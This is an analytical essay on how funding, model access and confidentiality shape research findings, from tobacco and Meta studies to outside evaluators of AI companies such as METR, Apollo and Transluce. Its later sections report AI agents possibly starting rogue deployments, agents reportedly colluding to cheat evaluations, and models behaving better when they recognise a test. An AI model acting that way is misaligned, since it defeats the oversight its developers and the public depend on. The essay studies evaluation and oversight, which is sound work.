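The research on sugary drinks is a smaller but similar case. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 systematic reviews of whether these drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, so there were 18 conclusions in all. Two researchers classified them without knowing who had funded the reviews, and agreed 93% of the time. Of the six conclusions by authors with ties to food companies, five reported no clear link between the drinks and weight gain, compared with two of the other 12.

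With so few reviews, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Authors with ties were five times as likely to find no clear link, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 19. Most of them wrote that the evidence was inconclusive, not that sugary drinks were harmless, but that can be enough to delay regulation. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the independent authors might be the biased ones, but thought this less likely because the best and largest trials in children also pointed to harm.

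Some industry-supported reviews also had weaker methods. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that most industry-supported meta-analyses omitted details that readers need to judge the underlying trials. Much of the difference between the groups came from reviews by Cochrane, which has high standards and does not accept industry support.

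Academics' right to publish and approve their own work, which defenders of tobacco industry funding often cite, may not be enough protection. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how a review with this funding changed its conclusions about smoke as a cause of infant deaths. Against that defence, the paper argues that the industry also pays to spread the messages it likes, so a favourable review can have much more influence than an unfavourable one.

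### How bias enters without fraud

Researchers can follow the rules, report their data accurately and still give a misleading answer. They make many reasonable choices when they design a study, and a funder can influence those choices directly or through industrial selection.

A study's result depends partly on what the product is compared with. A drug looks better against a low dose of a rival drug than against a full dose. Similarly, an AI company could test a new safeguard against a model with no safeguard, when users need to know whether it is better than a cheaper alternative.

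Researchers also choose an endpoint, the outcome they measure. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared one statin with another drug. All but three measured only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, in place of illness or death. The research on heart drugs similarly used a regular heartbeat in place of survival.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Twitter, which studied whether fact-checking notes by users reduced the spread of false posts. The company measured sharing only after a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Suppose a post gets 800 shares before its note appears and would get another 200 afterwards. If the note halved the later shares, Twitter could report a 50% reduction, although total sharing would have fallen by only 10%.

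The length of a study can also affect its findings. Experiments on social media often ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks. If the platform harms people over several years, a short break may not undo much of the harm, and the experiment will find little effect. The participants' friends also keep using the platform, so participants may still be affected by it after they leave. An experiment on emotional dependence on chatbots could have the same problems.

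Selective publication is the other major source of bias. If a safeguard does nothing, each test of it still has a 5% chance of looking successful at the usual threshold for statistical significance. After ten independent tests, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company could publish only that success and make the safeguard look effective without inventing any data.

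Facebook published a study showing that hate speech fell after it banned several important accounts. The bans came during a 2020 surge in hate speech that later subsided on all platforms, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no study published by Facebook of a failed measure against hate speech, so outsiders cannot tell how many other measures the company tried before the bans.

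Tobacco industry records show how far a sponsor can go in influencing published research. A German laboratory owned by Philip Morris found evidence suggesting that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. The laboratory did not publish that work, but it did publish a study linking lung cancer to green tea. In another case, a tobacco consultant published an analysis of Japanese couples that left out some of the data. E. Yano, one of the original investigators, had kept the full data and later showed that including the missing part changed the conclusion.

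In 1988, three tobacco companies also founded the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund outside scientists. Its scientific advisory board chose projects worth about $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993, and about 70% of them studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives chose another $4 million of projects, nearly two-thirds of which studied second-hand smoke. Bero reported that most of these measured how much smoke people breathed, not what it did to their health. The industry could then cite them to argue that exposure was too low to matter.

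In one of the Center's studies, the industry's trade association chose where researchers measured the smoke. In another, congressional investigators found altered and fabricated data. Choosing the sites could have biased the results almost as badly as this fraud, even if no one changed the data.

Later reviews can spread these biases. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was a nonprofit funded by Philip Morris International. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* found that several reviews the foundation funded relied on tobacco-funded papers without mentioning who had funded those papers.

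### The Meta election studies

The best-documented case from the technology industry is a collaboration between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and university researchers during the 2020 US election. Meta gave the academics data and let them run experiments on its platforms. The two academics who led the project already had ties to Meta, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's outside observer called this arrangement "independence by permission".

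In one experiment, people stopped using the platform before the election. Votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower in this group, a statistically significant difference by the usual 5% standard (p = 0.015). If leaving the platform had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 1.5% of the time.

However, the researchers had tested many outcomes, so they corrected for false positives. The adjusted value (q-value) was 0.076. Because that was above 0.05, they treated the effect as not significant.

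The correction was good practice, because one success in ten tests is weak evidence. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues objected that Meta had used looser standards in studies of its products' benefits. One study of well-being used a p-value threshold of 0.1, and studies of voter turnout used the ordinary 0.05. The Trump result would have counted as an effect under either threshold.

The inconsistent standards in these studies make a simple count of significant benefits and harms misleading. Reporting the size and uncertainty of every effect, and applying the same correction to benefits and harms, would solve this. The inconsistency does not prove that anyone chose a standard to get a particular answer, since the studies had different authors and purposes.

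Another experiment in the same collaboration compared Facebook's usual algorithmic news feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, but the published paper did not mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared Meta's use of these measures to putting filters on factory chimneys only while someone measures the pollution.

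Such changes can reverse a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that untrustworthy posts normally make up 10% of the algorithm's feed and 7% of the newest-first feed. The algorithm then raises the share by 3 percentage points. If temporary measures cut the algorithm's figure to 5% and leave the other feed unchanged, the algorithm appears to lower the share by 2 points. That measurement is accurate for the period, but it doesn't describe an ordinary month.

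The researchers defended their work by arguing that their preregistrations, the public plans they had filed before analysing the data, showed that they "didn't hide any of the results". But researchers can depart from such plans, and one of the collaboration's papers disclosed about three dozen departures. A plan also offers no protection if the company changes its product during the experiment and the paper does not report the change.

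The Wall Street Journal reported on some of the emergency measures in October 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. But the timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public, so nobody outside Meta can work out how much they altered the result.

CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement by a New York University research centre, emphasised that algorithms strongly affected what people saw. But changing them during the study did not shift political attitudes. Meta has cited the findings as evidence that its platforms affect politics less than many people assume. The temporary measures weaken that claim, because the experiment may have tested an unusually clean version of Facebook, but they do not disprove it.

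### Citations of company-funded AI papers

The largest dataset on AI research funding measures how much papers are cited, not whether their findings are biased. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using data up to 2022. It identified funders from each paper's acknowledgements and counted any that were neither public nor nonprofit as industry, so "Big Tech" in the title includes smaller companies. Industry-funded papers rose from 4% of the total in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true figures are probably higher because some authors leave funders out of their acknowledgements.

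| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index as a share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

The paper's main finding is that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. Larger groups usually have a higher h-index, so a paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact if it was industry-funded, and 893 if it had public or nonprofit funding.

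Group size alone could explain a good part of the gap. If doubling the number of citations required halves the number of papers that qualify, a random sample of 4,801 papers from the public and nonprofit group would have an h-index of about 390, or 8% of the sample. Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median industry-funded paper still has about twice as many citations.

More citations do not mean better research. Papers that introduce widely used tools are cited often, and companies make many of those tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, which researchers use to build AI models. Companies also recruit well-connected researchers whose work would attract attention anyway. Gnewuch and Ruas found a weak correlation, 0.133, between funding type and citations. They took this to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual method is to square the correlation,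 which gives less than 2%.

Their evidence that industry-funded research is inward-looking is also modest. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than papers in general cited them, but the gap was even larger for the other two groups. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 for papers with no stated funding. This could mean that industry-funded researchers follow fashions, or that they work on newer subjects.

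The data end just as ChatGPT appeared and cover all kinds of AI research. They contain no direct evidence about the accuracy of safety research or about nonprofits.

### What company support can improve

Some researchers distrust safety findings from companies. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies with human participants. Three interviewees questioned the rigour or neutrality of industry research. One of them, a manager at a European nonprofit, said that companies have commercial reasons to make their models look robust, and that people believe these companies because they employ the best scientists.

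Three critics are too few to show what the field thinks, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. The critics were also discussing companies' own research, not research by nonprofits that companies fund. Another interviewee suspected the opposite prejudice among safety researchers who think much of the good work happens outside traditional universities.

Critics and defenders both have reason to value what companies can provide. Bo and colleagues stress industry's skilled researchers and its data on how large numbers of people use AI. Without such data, a nonprofit may have to invent the conversations it tests, and may end up precisely measuring behaviour that hardly ever occurs.

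Computing power can also make results more reliable. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations. An evaluator would need to run about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is under 10%, so the evaluator would probably report no problem. Free use of the model would therefore improve the quality of this evaluator's work.

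Money matters even more for research with human participants. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a large grant. Another estimated that a paper using only computers can cost less than $1,000. Company cash could help nonprofits do the more expensive studies, but credits mostly lower the cost of studies that are already cheap. A nonprofit with plenty of credits and little cash may therefore run a simulation when it ought to study people.

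Better resources do not remove bias, and company money can improve a study's execution while making its conclusion less trustworthy. More participants would have made the Meta feed experiment more precise, but would not have shown how the feed worked in normal times. Drug companies' trials had better blinding than other trials and still favoured the sponsor more often.

### How to test safety nonprofits

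None of these AI studies compares safety nonprofits that take company money with those that do not. Gnewuch and Ruas compared papers, Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, and Bo and colleagues collected opinions. A direct comparison would have to account for differences in the subjects nonprofits choose and for how companies choose whom to support.

Evaluators are the best group for studying whether company money changes findings, because several of them can test the same models. If company A funds one nonprofit and no company funds another, a researcher can ask both to test models from A and from a rival, B. The table gives invented rates of unsafe behaviour.

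| Nonprofit | Company A's model | Company B's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has money from A | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Has no company money | 12% | 15% | 3 points |

Both nonprofits find B's model less safe than A's, but the gap is 7 points wider for the nonprofit that A funds. Comparing the gaps accounts for the possibility that one nonprofit is stricter in general, or that A's model really is safer. With only two nonprofits, the 7 points could be due to chance or to a test that happens to suit A's model, so a real study would need many more nonprofits.

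The people who judge the reports should not know who paid for them. As in the sugary drinks study, two readers could classify each conclusion independently, after someone has removed the names of the nonprofit, its funders and the companies. They should classify the results separately from the conclusions, to catch conclusions that are more favourable than the data. They also need to agree in advance on what "favourable" means, which is less obvious than in a drug trial because a report that a model has dangerous skills may embarrass its developer but also advertises how capable the model is.

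To study whether company money changes findings, researchers would need nonprofits to register each evaluation before starting it, so that they could count those that were never published. Funding records would have to include in-kind support and show whether money came from the company being tested or from a rival. To measure quality, an independent team could repeat a random sample of the tests and see whether it got the same results.

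Even then, a gap might mean that money had changed the nonprofits' judgement or that companies had picked lenient nonprofits to begin with. Following each nonprofit before and after its first company grant would help separate these explanations. Awarding grants by lottery among qualified applicants would be better still, because winners and losers would be alike on average before the money arrived.

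The study would also have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of reports by nonprofits without company money were favourable. With a bias as large as the one Cochrane found in trial conclusions, about 80% of reports by company-funded nonprofits would be favourable. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study would need roughly 80 reports in each group. The real number would be higher because reports by the same nonprofit tend to resemble one another, and a field this small might need several years to produce enough.

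## Model access as a form of payment

An evaluator can refuse an AI company's money and still depend on the company for unreleased models, records that only the company holds, extensive free usage, and invitations to do future evaluations. One donor's money can replace another's, but only OpenAI can give an evaluator access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

Outside evaluators used to have less access to models. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement, but it never had the version that OpenAI released and could not fine-tune the versions it had. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of skills such as cyberattacks and laboratory planning, and of whether the model would scheme.

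Testing a model shortly before its release also misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before customers get it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

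To study these things, evaluators have to work on the company's premises and with its records. This gives them much better evidence, but it also lets the company decide which rooms, files and people they see.

### How access can influence an honest evaluator

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator has a 90% chance of another invitation after each ordinary report. It can then expect nine more engagements on average (0.9 / 0.1). If including one harsh paragraph cut the chance of the next invitation to 60% and changed nothing after that, the expected number would fall to six (0.6 × 10).

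Even an evaluator that isn't greedy may leave the harsh paragraph out. It may sincerely believe that three more inspections would prevent more harm than one paragraph, and it may be right. But the same reasoning will apply to every later report, so an evaluator that always protects its future access may never write the criticism that the access was meant to allow.

Companies need evaluators too, which limits this pressure. A company can't vouch for itself convincingly, and only a few outside groups have the skill and reputation to do it. If a company cut off a respected evaluator's access, journalists and legislators would want to know why. This protects evaluators only if people find out, so their bargaining power depends heavily on whether they're allowed to discuss the terms of their access and how the engagement ended.

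### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

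Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could be made public. METR then wrote the industry-level report.

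The companies had no right to approve that report. They received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement over some earlier contracts, which required METR to submit its reports for review and approval.

A company that can veto a report can suppress its conclusion, whereas the power to withhold facts only lets it remove some of the evidence. If METR finds that monitoring at one company is weak and the company withholds the details, METR can still take the finding into account in its overall judgement, but readers may have to trust that judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

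METR tried to address this by adding a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that deciding what was important was subjective, and a number of interesting details that supported the report's main claims were removed without any note.

A company could also leave the project for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company left.

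Silent exits can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose 20 of the 100 companies in an industry have a serious safety problem. If half of those 20 leave and all the others stay, the report covers 90 companies, 10 of which have a serious problem. The evaluator would correctly report a rate of 11% among participants, although the industry's rate was 20%. If there are few companies, a single departure could remove the most important case.

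A company may benefit from the right to leave even if it never does. When it asks for a redaction, the evaluator knows it could lose everything the company has contributed if they fight over it for long.

METR was unusually frank about how this had affected its behaviour. Its work relies on good relationships with companies, and it said this had influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions, such as its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It had also avoided inviting prominent comparisons between companies, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. METR nevertheless stands by its claims and conclusions.

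The omissions may be harmless, because any careful researcher would drop a claim that was both weak and irrelevant. They bias the report towards the companies only if METR kept some equally weak claims that made a company look good. In that case, the report would be biased even if every remaining claim were true.

Leaving out comparisons probably harms the public more. A company has less reason to build a reputation for safety if the best-informed evaluator avoids discussing which companies are more careful. But four competitors might never have agreed to take part in a public ranking.

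In response to METR's summary, one reader wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary pilot, because a company loses very little by staying out. It would be less true if taking part became normal, because people would then notice which companies were missing. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

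### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, three outside researchers investigated a July incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

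Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after the first data proved too limited. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions during a busy period, and raised its usual limits on how fast they could use its models.

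The researchers took no payment, in line with METR's standard policy. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that they used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits to analyse the material. That is about as much as eight of the largest grants in Thinking Machines Lab's credit scheme. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than that to provide, since it doesn't pay its own retail price.

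Credits give the investigators less personal reason to please the company than a fee would. But three people could hardly have done the work without the credits, given how much material they had to read in so little time. An evaluator that would otherwise have to find $400,000 for each investigation depends on the company to be able to investigate at all.

The inquiry was limited to seven questions and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. It excluded related incidents before and after that week, OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on the outsiders' work. The outsiders didn't see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so their inquiry can't count as an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

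OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers that something was missing. If they had failed to do so for an important redaction, a statement at the top of the report would have disclosed this. The published statement contains no such disclosure.

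OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Authors often accept such suggestions from reviewers, and many of the changes may have been improvements. But emphasis and tone are part of how a report presents its evidence, and readers can't tell which parts changed from the draft.

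Critics objected to calling the result independent. One argued that no other industry would use the word for a report that the company under investigation could redact. OpenAI could also cut off access, end the free credits or not invite anyone next time, so it could get the good publicity of an independent investigation without real scrutiny. This critic praised the investigators and blamed only OpenAI's terms. The critic proposed that companies grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, can demand, and that the law require them to do so after incidents above a certain severity if they refuse.

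Others complained that the team was far too small and addressed far too few questions. The investigators couldn't ask, for instance, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and they couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. They also relied on another OpenAI model to read many of the transcripts, which critics considered unsafe in an investigation of OpenAI's models.

In their report, Wijk and colleagues called the inquiry an excellent precedent. They thought it very valuable to bring in outside researchers early, while the company is still working out what happened. They also devoted a section to the limits of their work. OpenAI said that its own researchers no longer had access to the main model either.

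Both sides are partly right, partly because they mean different things by "independent". The investigators formed their own view of the evidence and took no fee, but the critics are right that OpenAI controlled which evidence the investigators could see and publish, and whether there would be another investigation. Like Meta's election studies, this was "independence by permission". Such a report is still much better than having only the company's version, and because the investigators published their terms, readers can decide how much to discount its findings.

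### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the heads of several AI companies promised to give evaluators more access. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". Evaluators who work inside a company on these terms are called embedded evaluators.

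More than 100 researchers then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September about what such a promise should involve. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also said that no AI company should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. They asked companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them explain where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff.

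*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, called for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promises might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had no influence on real decisions.

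OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

Rules that delay the publication of a flaw are normal in computer security, where publishing too early helps attackers. Such a rule makes sense for a gap in a model's safeguards, but less so for a finding about the company's conduct, such as a safety test that it skipped before a release. No attacker could exploit that finding, and a delay would mainly give the company time to prepare its answer.

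On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also listed protocols on scope, secure workspaces, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Much of the detail is in separate agreements that differ between assessors.

#### Who does what

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, the largest such assignment for which a team size is public. They are looking for subversion, in which a model secretly works against the people or systems meant to control it. They want to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI used its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind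 it.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can choose what to search for and which experiments to try within the agreed access, but it cannot choose a different run.

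Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will begin a six-week pilot in early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking capture its models' behavior. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug a training run. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

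#### Money and conflicts of interest

Transluce describes its payment terms most clearly. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, but OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. METR also generally takes no payment for such assessments. Apollo and Goodfire may have different terms, because each assessor signed its own agreement.

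Goodfire's position looks the most commercial. Mowshowitz thought its assignment resembled contract work, and noted a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and that OpenAI has reportedly wanted to buy, is a weaker outside check than an evaluator that writes mainly for the public. If Goodfire is doing substantial paid work for OpenAI, it would also break the open letter's rule on other significant business.

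OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because the team will see trade secrets. But the usual worry about conflicts of interest is that an assessor is too close to the company, and the company is poorly placed to judge that. OpenAI could also use its veto to exclude a well-known critic without giving that as the reason.

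Cooling-off periods in other fields typically make people wait before working for an organisation they have inspected. AI safety particularly needs such a rule because many of Anthropic's early fellows later joined the company. Someone who spends four months inside OpenAI and wants a job there has a personal reason to be agreeable, even if their employer accepts no money.

#### Redactions and disputes

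Transluce controls the content of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI will see the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will test at least one of them.

The second restriction removes much of what the public might hope to learn from an evaluator with inside access. If some of the worst risks appear in models before their release, as Apollo argues, Transluce could find one and be unable to include it in its public report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has real power because the foundation controls the company, but it is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

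Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the same committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI at least risks public criticism if it refuses.

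Under its terms, Apollo can be asked by OpenAI to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These grounds may be hard to separate in practice, since most unfavourable findings about internal systems rest on confidential information. Apollo can still explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

A further rule covers what employees tell Apollo's team. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and describe how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against hearsay, since the engineer could be wrong, but it also means that a true and damaging remark may reach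 the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The table compares the terms of METR's risk report, the August inquiry and the two embedded pilots with the most detailed published terms.

| | Risk report, METR | August inquiry, Wijk and colleagues | Pilot, Transluce | Pilot, Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Process designed by METR, for four companies | Seven questions, mostly about one week | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Four questions about subversion, extent now disputed |
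| What the company supplied | Internal models and non-public information | Transcripts, staff time, about $400,000 in credits | Models, transcripts, computing, workspace | Models, training and monitoring records, computing |
| Redaction | Each company, for its own non-public information | OpenAI, for anything non-public except the general terms | OpenAI may request cuts, and internal-only models are off limits | OpenAI may request cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
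| Control over access | Any company could leave silently | OpenAI decided on return visits | OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI pre-approves the staff who may talk freely |
| Say over the final text | Advance notice only | Redactions, plus comments that led to edits | Advance review, with editorial control left to Transluce | Employees' remarks need confirmation or other evidence |

The embedded assessors have much more time on site than the August investigators had, and they negotiated more detailed rules on redaction. Companies still had the least say over the final text in METR's risk report. But that report also had the silent exit, which is hard to imagine for the embedded pilots because OpenAI announced all four by name, and people would notice if one ended early.

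#### The objections

Critics mostly complained that the access fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

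Under Apollo's rules, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Such an employee therefore can't talk privately with the assessors about a safety failure that worries them. Employees with the most to report may also be the most reluctant to have OpenAI informed first.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators in August, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI had since fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety. Korbak may therefore be biased against the company, but knows better than most people what outside investigators need.

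OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

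The assessors don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the partners were credible, but he agreed that it did not meet the promise. OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. That may well be true, since the accord is a separate and apparently weaker pledge.

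In early December, the dispute shifted from the terms to how OpenAI was applying them. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought such limited access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

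It is too early to tell who is right about the scope. OpenAI had promised access to selected models and training checkpoints for the first stage, and the two sides may have understood "selected" differently. If Meinke is right, the restriction is serious, because Apollo wants to know whether training encourages subversion, and finding no sign of this in one part of one model's training would be little evidence about the rest.

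Apollo went ahead with the pilot even though it had already said that the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. This clearly shows its dependence on OpenAI for access, since refusing would have upheld those standards but taught Apollo nothing about OpenAI's training. Apollo let OpenAI use its name, but it also negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, a dispute like this one could have stayed private until the final report, or permanently.

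### Keeping the companies' secrets

Evaluators also accept limits on what they say outside their reports. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. The strictest level covers information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR will test them and which company made them. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

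New METR employees practise for awkward questions in live mock interviews. METR warns them that even a denial can give away a secret, because saying that METR doesn't have access to one model narrows down which models it might have. For similar reasons, its list of easy mistakes includes betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

METR staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. For example, they may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company's model is close to being able to do a certain task.

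Without confidentiality rules, companies would be foolish to share anything, because a leak about an unreleased model could help a competitor or an attacker. But the rules also prevent some of the best-informed outsiders from using what they know. For example, if a senator claims that no AI system can yet carry out a particular dangerous task, a METR researcher who has seen one do it can't correct the claim unless the evidence is already public.

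Secrecy within METR also lowers the quality of its research, because colleagues who aren't on a project can't look at the model's answers and notice if the team has misread them.

Under its policy, METR also treats its funding and its relationships with AI companies as information that may need protection. Outsiders may not know which company METR is working with during an evaluation. If METR comments on that company's safety policy in the same month, readers cannot tell that the company is also giving METR access to its models.

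## Donors whose wealth is AI company stock

A nonprofit that refuses money, credits and access from every AI company can still depend on those companies' success, because many of its possible donors own their shares. The nonprofit's findings can raise or lower the value of a donor's shares, and so change how much the donor can give, even if the donor doesn't work at an AI company and has no say over what it does.

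### What a finding can cost a donor

Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of one company's stock and spends 5% of its wealth each year, or $500 million. One of its grantees finds a serious danger, and the finding lowers the share price by 20%. The stock is now worth $8 billion, so the foundation's annual grants fall to $400 million for as long as the price stays down. Some foundations avoid sudden cuts by basing their budget on the average value of their assets over several years. With a three-year average, this foundation's grants would fall to about $467 million in the first year, $433 million in the second and $400 million in the third.

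A donor can also profit from a finding, for instance one that damages a rival of the company whose stock the donor holds. The table shows how hypothetical changes in the stock price would affect the same foundation.

| Event | Share price | Yearly grants |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a rival's model is unsafe, and customers switch | +2% | +$10m |
| A report delays the company's next launch by a few months | −1% | −$5m |
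| Research persuades lawmakers to limit the size of new models | −20% | −$100m |
| Investors lose confidence in the whole AI industry | −60% | −$300m |

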